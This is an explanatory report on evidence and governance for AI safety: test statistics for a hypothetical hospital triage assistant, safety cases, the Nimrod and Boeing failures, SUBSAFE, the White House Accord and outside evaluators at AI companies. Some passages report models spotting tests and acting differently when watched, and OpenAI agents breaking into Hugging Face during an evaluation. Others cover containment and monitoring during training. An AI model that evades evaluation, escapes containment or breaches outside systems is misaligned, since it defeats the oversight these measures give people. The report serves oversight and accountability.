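A single miss among the 1,200 leaves the claim unproven, because the test then supports only a rate below about 0.4%. The assistant may still be well within the limit, and the head of engineering could fairly say there is no evidence it is unsafe. *Affirmative safety* points out that in high-risk industries the burden of proof is usually on the developer. By that standard, a board should treat an unproven claim as a reason to wait.

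A test that allows no misses can also fail good systems. The last column of this table shows how often an assistant would pass if it missed only one emergency in 2,000, which is five times better than the limit.

| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed to support 0.25% | Chance that the good assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 55% |
| 1 | 1,900 | 75% |
| 2 | 2,520 | 87% |
| 3 | 3,100 | 93% |

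A larger test that permits a few misses is therefore fairer to the engineers without lowering the standard for patients. The board has to choose the row before the test begins, as with any pass mark.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If a nurse writes 30 descriptions of emergencies and a program rewords each one ten times, the team has 300 messages but may have little more than 30 independent tests. An assistant that doesn't recognise one description of a stroke will probably miss all ten versions. Thirty tests without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 10%.

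Smaller groups of patients need large samples of their own. Patients who write poor English send one in ten of the hospital group's emergency messages, so a random sample of 1,200 emergencies would include about 120 of theirs. Even if the assistant caught all 120, the result would support only a miss rate below 2.5% for these patients, and the board's limit for them is 0.5%. Showing that the assistant meets that limit would take 600 of their emergencies with none missed. These patients send 40 a month, so the hospital group would need 15 months to collect enough, unless it borrowed messages from other hospitals.

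Testing alone becomes impractical for very rare failures. To support a claim that a chatbot gives fatal advice less than once in a million conversations, testers would need three million conversations without fatal advice and somebody competent to judge each one. *Affirmative safety* suggests adding evidence about how the developer trained the model and what happens inside it. As of 2024, according to the paper, research on the inside of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen such a claim.

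### How a true result can mislead

An engineer who honestly reports no misses in 1,200 emergencies may still be wrong about the assistant. *Affirmative safety* notes that test results are more convincing when the inputs are numerous, varied and representative of real use. Testing on many unrepresentative inputs can give false confidence.

Suppose the assistant catches every clearly written emergency message but misses 2% of the vague ones, such as "I feel odd". In real use, 30% of emergency messages are vague, so the assistant misses 0.6% overall, more than twice the limit. But the people who wrote the test were medically trained, and only 60 of their 1,200 messages were vague, so the assistant has about a 30% chance of a perfect score. A director can uncover this problem by asking to read 20 test messages next to 20 real ones.

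A team can also make a test easier after a failure, often without meaning to. Suppose the assistant misses four emergencies, and the engineers ask the doctors to look at those four again. The doctors decide that two were not emergencies. They may be right, but they did not re-examine the messages the assistant caught, so their corrections could only improve the score. The doctors should review either a random sample of all the messages or none.

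Running a test repeatedly also raises the chance of a pass by luck. An assistant whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing a single test. If the engineers test ten such versions on separate samples and report only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. If they reuse messages each time, they may also be adjusting the assistant to the test. The board should ask for the results of every run, including the ones the team abandoned.

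Tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead if the testers give up early. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success. The results also depend on the testers' tools. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) recall in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that people at first assumed models that only produced text could not carry out projects with many steps. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a model to do this, and no internal audit of the model had tested for it. A leader can ask what a determined person with a month and a good budget would have tried that the testers did not.

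Even a good test result stops being reliable evidence when the system changes. Manheim and colleagues describe how OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying model and then added images in less than a year. They argue that audit standards written for one version can soon become inadequate for the next. Changes outside the model can matter as much. If the hospital's web team limits messages to 200 characters to make the page tidier, patients will leave out symptoms, and the old test will be little evidence of how the assistant handles the shorter messages.

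Finally, a model may detect the test and behave differently, as Bengio and colleagues warned in 2026. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use, though less reliably than people could. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 tell developers to track the problem. *Affirmative safety* describes two hypothetical models that give identical answers in a test, although one follows instructions whether or not it thinks somebody is watching and the other follows them only when it thinks somebody is. More of the same testing could not tell them apart. The hospital can reduce the risk by mixing unmarked test messages into the ordinary stream and comparing the results with those of the formal test. A developer of a highly capable model cannot rely on this alone, because the model may notice subtler clues.

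### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument from the results in a test report to what will probably happen to patients. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets the standard as "acceptably safe", so the writers of a safety case need to know what limit the leader has set. The definition in the British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* also requires the argument to be comprehensible, so a board that cannot follow it has good reason to send it back.

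A safety case should contain a claim, the evidence, an argument connecting the two, and the strongest counter-argument anyone has found. The hospital group's might go like this:

- **Claim:** Version 4 will miss no more than one emergency in 400 among adults who write in English.
- **Evidence:** It missed two out of 2,600 in the audit team's test.
- **Argument:** The team drew the test messages at random from real emergencies of the past 18 months, so the miss rate in the test should be close to the miss rate in use.
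- **Counter-argument:** The team found those emergencies by checking who later arrived at the group's own emergency departments. Patients who stayed at home and died are missing, and they may be the ones who described their symptoms most vaguely.

The counter-argument is serious, and a director can follow it without knowing any statistics. The audit team could respond by searching death records for patients who had sent a message in the week before they died. If it found 30 more emergencies and the assistant had caught them all, the claim that the requirement has been met would be stronger. If the assistant had missed three, the claim would be in doubt despite the excellent test result.

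Safety cases became common in Britain after an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. According to the Military Aviation Authority, Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, saw a safety case as a way for operators to show themselves that their activities were safe, and as part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator. Safety cases therefore make the people who understand the system responsible for showing that it is safe.

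In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make a separate safety argument. The Authority explains that this works because airlines operate in stable, well-understood conditions, whereas conditions for military aircraft vary so much that the operator needs a single argument covering everything. A hospital with an AI assistant is closer to the military case. Its supplier can make an argument about the model (how far to trust the supplier's tests is a separate problem), but only the hospital can connect that argument to its own patients and nurses.

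### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire suppression system. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the investigation and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

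The Nimrod already had a safety case, which should have identified this danger. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's finding that the safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. The review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fatal hazard was both. At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

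Two other organisations were supposed to check BAE's work. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. If a minister had asked whether an independent expert had approved the safety case, the correct answer would have been yes.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the officials accepted the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The aircrew and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. According to the Military Aviation Authority, people could see the full safety case only on one particular computer terminal at a BAE site.

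The mechanics could have corrected at least one serious error. The safety case put the rate of fuel coupling leaks at one per million flying hours. The review found that the fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988 and was having one a fortnight by 2006.

Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because much of it came from before the manufacturer fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989 and before the RAF began using the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who made a related point about the space shuttle Challenger. If engineers don't completely understand a danger, the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't guarantee that there won't be one next time.

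An official without an engineering degree could have found out that the work was unfinished by asking how many hazards were still open, how many the authors had not classified, and which mechanic had checked the leak figure.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted the Ministry to write its own short, easily understood cases, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", because people who set out to prove that something is safe tend to find that it is. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, had similarly suggested arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe".

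Kelly also warned about the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write when the design is already final and nobody wants to pay for changes. Such a safety case explains why each defect is acceptable. If engineers start the safety case early, they can still fix the defects they find. In the hospital group, the audit team should begin its argument when the board writes the requirement, rather than a month before the launch.

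People who write a safety case in-house may have reasons to want it approved, which is a problem the old system was meant to solve. Kelly said that a safety case needs both people who can write one and people who can criticise it, and that organisations often forget the second skill. It would probably be best for the hospital's nurses and engineers to write the safety case together and for somebody outside the project to criticise it. The critic should have to submit written objections, because an adviser can sign a safety case without reading it but would find it much harder to fake a specific objection to page 12.

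### Safety cases for training AI models

OpenAI has proposed something similar for the training of its most capable models. In July 2026, during an evaluation, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

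OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. In it, the company said that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

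According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training, the training team would write a safety case covering alignment, containment (keeping the model inside a closed computing environment) and monitoring. Another employee would write a dissent report identifying weaknesses in the argument and independently assessing the risk, and the training team would have to reply. Senior leaders would then review the case, and each could veto the training run. If a new security flaw undermined the argument, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause all runs that relied on that argument.

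The dissent report is a good safeguard against what went wrong with the Nimrod, because it makes somebody look for faults and write them down, but it could still become a formality. After a year, OpenAI's board could ask how many dissent reports had delayed or changed a training run. If none had, either the training teams were very careful or the dissenters were too reluctant to object.

A safety case for training has an additional weakness because the model it concerns does not fully exist yet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it relies more on containment and monitoring during training because it is less certain of the model's alignment at that stage. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment, and it considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. But a model in training may become better at breaking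 out than any of the models that tested the containment. OpenAI would need evidence that the containment could hold such a model, or a rule for stopping the run when the new model becomes as good at breaking out as the models that did the testing.

Outsiders also have limited means of checking the argument. According to Bu, OpenAI would publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents, but the safety cases themselves would go to internal overseers and auditors. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the guidelines would be enough, but thought OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it fully carried them out. In its November post, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It added that the new requirements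 slowed its releases.

### What slides leave out

Safety cases run to many pages, so directors usually see a few slides instead. A NASA presentation is the best-known example of what slides can leave out. In January 2003, insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia shortly after launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers briefed managers on whether the foam could have broken through the shuttle's protective tiles. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which sounded reassuring because it suggested that the engineers' computer model tended to overestimate damage.

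The slide's most important fact was at the bottom, in smaller type. The piece of foam that hit Columbia's wing had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, while the pieces in the test data were three cubic inches. The tests therefore gave very little information about the effect of a piece 640 times as large. The words "significant" and "significantly" also appeared on the slide five times with no amount attached. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

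Drawing on an analysis by the information designer Edward Tufte, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in 2003 that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to life. The board criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers. The slide was only one of several failures, and engineers had also asked for pictures of the damaged wing and not received them. But nobody had hidden the figure of 1,920 cubic inches, and it still did not alarm the people who needed it.

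According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the Nimrod Review devotes most of a chapter to comparing the two disasters and lists "PowerPoint engineering" among the causes they share. Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry to discourage PowerPoint because it makes people watch instead of think.

The hospital group could lose information in the same way as its test result passes upwards:

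| Who writes it | What it says |
|---|---|
| Audit team | The assistant missed two of 2,600 emergencies. Both messages came from the 260 written in poor English. |
| Project manager | The assistant missed two of 2,600 emergencies. We are doing further work on language. |
| Head of engineering | The assistant caught 99.9% of emergencies. |
| Board slide | Safety testing: complete. |

Each statement is true, and each writer was trying to save the next reader's time. But the board never learns that the assistant missed 0.8% of emergencies among the patients it serves worst, which is above the 0.5% limit for those patients.

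Sending directors the full test report would solve this only if they read it, and Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases were too long. One page of full sentences and numbers is a reasonable compromise, provided the audit team writes it and nobody edits it before it reaches the board.

### A one-page evidence form

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the requirement? | The assistant may miss no more than one emergency in 400, and no more than one in 200 among patients who write poor English. It may raise false alarms on no more than 5% of ordinary messages. |
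| What did we test? | Version 4.0 at the cautious setting, with messages in English from adults. |
| Who ran the test? | The clinical audit team. It does not report to engineering. |
| Who set the pass mark, and when? | The board, on 12 January: no more than two misses in 2,600. The test began on 2 February. |
| Where did the cases come from? | We drew 2,600 emergencies and 50,000 ordinary messages at random from the past 18 months. Two out of three doctors agreed that each emergency needed help within an hour. |
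| What happened? | The assistant missed two emergencies (0.08%) and raised 2,350 false alarms (4.7%). |
| What does this support at 95% confidence? | A miss rate below 0.25%. |
| Which group did worst? | Patients who write poor English. The assistant missed two of their 260 emergencies (0.8%), which supports only a rate below 2.4%. |
| Were there earlier runs? | One. Version 3 missed nine of 2,600 different emergencies in November. |
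| What did we leave out? | Photographs, which we have switched off. |
| What has changed since the test? | Nothing yet. The web team wants to shorten the message box in April, and we would have to repeat the test first. |
| What is the strongest objection? | A night nurse pointed out that our cases exclude patients who never reached our emergency departments. We are searching death records and will report by 20 March. |
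| Has the assistant met the requirement? | Overall miss rate: yes, subject to the search of death records. False alarms: yes. Patients who write poor English: not shown. |
| What do we recommend? | Do not launch in March. After the engineers have worked on the two failures, we will repeat the whole test on the new version with fresh messages. We will add a separate test of 950 emergencies from patients who write poor English, borrowed from other hospitals, with no more than one miss allowed. |
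| Who signs this form? | The head of clinical audit, who will bring the full report to the board meeting. |

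## Who can stop a release, and who reports to whom

The hospital group's head of clinical audit has recommended that the message-sorting assistant should not launch in March. Suppose the chief executive has already told the newspapers that it will. If he sets her budget, decides her pay and draws up the board's agenda, he can put her form at the back of a 300-page pack, or ask her to agree a friendlier wording with the engineers first. He doesn't have to break any rule to do this. Whether the board's requirement holds depends on who may stop the launch, and on whether the auditor can reach the board without going through him. (The hospital group and its staff are still invented.)

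### The three lines of defence

Many banks and other large companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called lines of defence. *Three lines of defence against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies could do the same.

The first line is the people who build and run the system, who also manage its risks because they are closest to them. Schuett would give initial responsibility to the leader of each research project and final responsibility to a single executive, such as the chief technology officer, since sharing final responsibility tends to dilute it. The second line, usually risk managers and lawyers, helps and challenges the first but is still part of management. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the work of the other two and reports directly to the board.

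At the hospital group, the engineers and ward managers would be the first line, a patient safety team the second, and the clinical audit team the third. A university department might act as an outside evaluator and test the assistant. A committee of non-executive directors would hear from all of them.

Schuett thinks directors need an independent ally inside the company because they rely so heavily on the executives they oversee. Internal audit can be that ally only if it reports straight to the directors. He would also give the chief risk officer, who leads the second line, a separate way to report to the board's risk committee.

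Schuett argues that outside evaluators cannot replace internal auditors, because they may lack context, companies may not show them confidential research, and an audit captures only one moment. But Schuett also cites studies of other industries, which found that people often thought internal auditors stepped in too late, and that some auditors sided with the managers they were supposed to watch. A board should probably use both internal auditors and outside evaluators if it can afford to.

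Critics of the model also point out that second-line staff can be too close to the people who earn the profits, and may not know enough to challenge them. They may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Extra checkers can also make everyone less careful. Schuett quotes the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The Nimrod's safety case had two sets of checkers, and neither read it properly.

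There is little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though their perception may be wrong. Schuett admits that his case for the model rests mostly on plausibility, and he thinks how a company sets it up matters more than whether it adopts it.

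### Appointment, money and silence

A checker who looks independent on an organisation chart may still fear for her job. The hospital group's board can reduce that fear by deciding who appoints each checker, who pays and who can dismiss. It should also decide what happens if a checker has not reported by launch day. This is one reasonable set of choices:

| Checker | Who appoints and dismisses | Who controls the money | If the checker has not reported |
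|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety team | The chief executive, but the board committee must agree to any dismissal | The chief executive, in a budget separate from engineering's | No launch |
| Clinical audit team | The board committee | The board committee, once a year | No launch |
| Outside evaluator | The board committee | The group pays a fixed fee, whatever the result | No launch for a new use; minor updates may go ahead |
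| Board committee | The full board | The full board | No launch |

The last column matters because it affects whether executives give the audit team enough staff. If a launch goes ahead when the auditors haven't responded, an understaffed team in effect approves every launch it has no time to review, and an executive in a hurry benefits from keeping it understaffed. If the launch has to wait for their response, the same executive has a good reason to give them what they need. Building codes work the second way, since a new block of flats stays empty until an official has inspected it.

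Waiting can also put patients at risk, since a committee that meets every three months could hold up a repair that would protect them. For an urgent fix, the medical director can grant a 30-day waiver and report it to the committee. Switching the assistant off should never need permission.

The outside evaluator's fee is harder to arrange, because an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. Having the committee, rather than the engineers or the chief executive, choose the evaluator weakens that incentive but does not remove it. A regulator or an industry fund could choose and pay the evaluator instead, but a hospital group cannot set up either by itself.

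### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Boeing shows what can happen when a board has no channel for safety information. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 189 and 157 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated.

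The court's opinion in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) describes the board's conduct in detail, but its facts come from the shareholders' complaint and the documents attached to it. The judge had to decide only whether the case could go ahead. The case then settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid, so no trial tested the allegations.

According to the complaint, none of the five committees on Boeing's board was responsible for airplane safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but concentrated on production and money, and it never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding in 2019.

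The board approved the aircraft in August 2011. It was an older model redesigned with larger engines, and three people who were present said no director asked how the engines would affect safety. The board then left the final specifications to the chief executive, James McNerney, who did not have to come back for approval.

In 2013 some Boeing engineers proposed a feature that would detect false readings from the sensor, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In 2018 a senior manager at the factory warned that he had seen the military shut down operations for less. His superior replied, "The military isn't a profit making organization." Boeing had an internal Safety Review Board for such concerns, but mid-level managers ran it and it had no link to the directors, who heard none of these complaints.

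After the first crash, the chief executive, by then Dennis Muilenburg, took a week to contact the board. He told the directors that the aircraft was safe, and later invited them to an "optional" telephone call. Meanwhile the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, estimated that MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing corrected it. The board met for two days in December, with five minutes on the agenda for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February the board decided to put off any investigation. The second aircraft crashed less than two weeks later. The directors did not discuss grounding the fleet until after the FAA had grounded it.

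Muilenburg was an engineer, but his technical knowledge did not make up for the missing channel. A safety committee might have done better, but it would not have been enough by itself, because if Muilenburg had been its only source, it would have heard that the aircraft was safe. The committee the board set up in April 2019 held 18 fact-finding sessions with experts, and more than half of them had only one director present.

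One director, Arthur Collins, had begun every board meeting at Medtronic, a medical device maker, with product quality and safety, before anybody mentioned money. He told a colleague that this showed everyone in the company what its leaders cared about most, though he found the effect hard to measure.

### What the law expects of directors

The shareholders relied on a duty of oversight from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a health-care company. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them of serious risks and breaches of the law, and they must not ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win such cases. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* repeats the courts' description of Caremark as possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on.

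The duty became more demanding in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the board had made no real effort to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for the company. Judges have since applied the same reasoning to a drug company, as Sidley recounts, and then to Boeing. In the Boeing case, Zurn held that the shareholders had adequately alleged both failures, the missing reporting system and the ignored warning. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Boeing* that directors in such cases may be personally liable even if they are independent of management.

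A court could well regard safety as mission critical for a company that builds highly capable AI models. Its directors would then be foolish to have no committee, no regular report and no minutes on safety. But the duty protects the company and its investors. Zurn acknowledged that the main victims were the people who died and their families, and that it might seem callous to treat shareholders as another set of victims. The duty also mostly concerns whether directors made an honest effort, so a mediocre reporting system may satisfy it.

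### How the US Navy certifies submarines

The navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, gives checkers the power that Boeing's engineers lacked. On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive with 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that the navy thinks a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, salt water shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

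The Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. At its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the testing did not delay the vessel. Of those, 14% were substandard, which suggests the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. The shipyard had good evidence of danger but put the schedule ahead of looking for the rest.

The navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. It covers only what keeps water out and what lets a submarine recover from flooding, while other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Sullivan called its requirements "clear, concise, non-negotiable". Keeping the list narrow makes strictness practical, because engineers who had to treat every preference as non-negotiable would soon start making exceptions.

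Three independent offices have to agree before a submarine goes to sea:

- The programme manager runs the construction or repair and is responsible for its cost and schedule.
- The technical authority sets the technical requirements and is the only one that can approve a departure from them.
- The safety and quality office audits the work.

The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official in the presence of the other two. Any of them can stop the process until the problem is resolved, and the official must also hear dissenting opinions. Navy slides published by the National Academies call this arrangement "separation of powers". A manager who is six weeks late cannot waive a requirement, because that power belongs to an office that is not responsible for the schedule.

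Workers must also record and sign for what they did. Without that record, the navy will not certify the work, however well they did it, and the submarine stays in port.

The navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost around 13 more by the time Sullivan testified in 2003. It lost only one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. SUBSAFE had not certified that submarine.

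The comparison probably overstates the programme's effect. The earlier period includes both world wars and many small, primitive submarines, and the navy also improved its designs and training for other reasons. Sullivan told Congress that the evidence on Scorpion pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have prevented, but NAVSEA, the naval command that runs the programme, describes the causes as unknown, so the loss may count against SUBSAFE. Even if it does, the fall from 16 losses to one is hard to explain without giving the programme some of the credit.

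The program's success made people complacent. A review in the mid-1980s found that they had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. The navy created the separate safety office only in 1985, because it wanted stronger checks on compliance. Every year, staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, to remind people who never knew the Thresher's crew that the paperwork is meant to prevent such losses.

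An AI developer could copy the three offices fairly easily. A product manager would present each major model, an independent technical authority would own the few non-negotiable requirements, and an assurance office would check the evidence. But all three might agree that a model is safe and be wrong, because it is harder to tell whether a model is safe than whether a weld is sound. The developer would also have to reserve full certification for new models and large changes, because models change so often.

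### The White House Accord

Six American companies have promised a version of these lines of defence. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it fits on one page. Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

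The Accord has four layers. On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on dates for them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What each company promised in September | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous capabilities and make sure they do not break into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
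| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Hear from the teams and the auditors, and make sure problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The board committee hears directly from internal and external auditors, a feature Boeing lacked. But under this schedule, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply, and before its committee has met to review compliance. In that case, management will probably choose the auditor.

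The accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, requires companies to make sure that problems are "remediated", but none of its four layers names a person who can hold back a model until that happens. A company could release a model in March, fix its problems in June and reasonably claim to have kept its promise.

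Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm that helped to design the controls should not also judge them. Desai would have assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they start and have someone else review the quality of their work. Her company sells AI assessments and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms, but readers can check her criticism against the Accord's single page of text. Business Standard's *US AI accord* makes the same point more neutrally, reporting that the Accord sets up no common auditor or testing method.

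The signatories have promised to meet and agree standards themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that those three companies want to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. The companies know more about the technology than any government department does, but they would be writing standards that they have to meet themselves. Outsiders will therefore need to see who votes on the standards and whether anybody without a stake in an AI company can block a weak one.

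### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two of the signatories had named outside evaluators before the December meeting. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, access similar to that of its own employees. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.

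Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. This is a sensible compromise, because some details of a model's weaknesses would help attackers, and a company with an unlimited right to redact could remove whatever embarrassed it. The terms were hard to reach. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both initially wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

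Anthropic plans to give evaluators three levels of access, and those on the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is on that level while it reviews one chapter of a risk report. If its review never appears, readers will not know whether SecureBio was slow or Anthropic refused to approve it.

Anthropic expects evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. That is stricter than anything in the Accord. Anthropic has also named Accenture as an evaluator, but Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt its models, so it is less clear how Accenture will avoid that dependence.

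OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators, listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Its work may be the most useful of the four, but it is closer to the second line of defence than to independent assurance, even though Goodfire will publish its findings.

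Both companies chose their own evaluators, a weakness that experts raised with Reuters. The agreements give evaluators access and, mostly, the right to publish, but not the power to stop a release. A published report can embarrass a company into waiting, but only if it comes out before the release. A leader at either company could easily strengthen the arrangement by sending each evaluator's report to the board committee before a release decision and letting the evaluator meet the committee without management present.

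### Board-level bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the board of the for-profit company.

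A committee that can halt a release is weaker than one that has to sign it, because the release goes ahead if the first has too little time or information to object. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, management decides after hearing from an internal group of safety advisers, and the board can reverse the decision. Under rules like those of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, the release would need a signature.

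Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. These trustees can choose a majority of the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. This power could affect the company's priorities for years, but the trustees do not approve individual releases, so using it to stop an imminent release would be slow. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

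Formal powers also depend on whether the people who hold them can keep their positions after using them. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A committee that blocks a popular release should expect similar pressure. It will be in a stronger position if it can point to a written requirement and a failed test rather than only a general loss of confidence.

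### What the rules demand of management

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring the three lines of defence. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that accept its safety chapter must assign four responsibilities for the most serious risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The board or one of its committees handles oversight, and the people who provide assurance report to that body. Signatories must also give these people enough money, staff and access to do the work. For a new model, signatories need independent outside evaluators unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

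California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they ensure staff follow it. They must also explain how far they use outside assessors, but they need not hire any. The law's most useful requirement for management is that a large developer must give employees a way to report dangers anonymously, update them monthly on its response, and pass the reports and its responses to its officers and directors at least every quarter. At Boeing, a rule like this might have brought the factory manager's warning to the board.

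New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including the requirement to publish a framework, but it gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a serious safety incident.

Such laws also give prosecutors rules to enforce. ITPro reports that in November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on the allegation yet.

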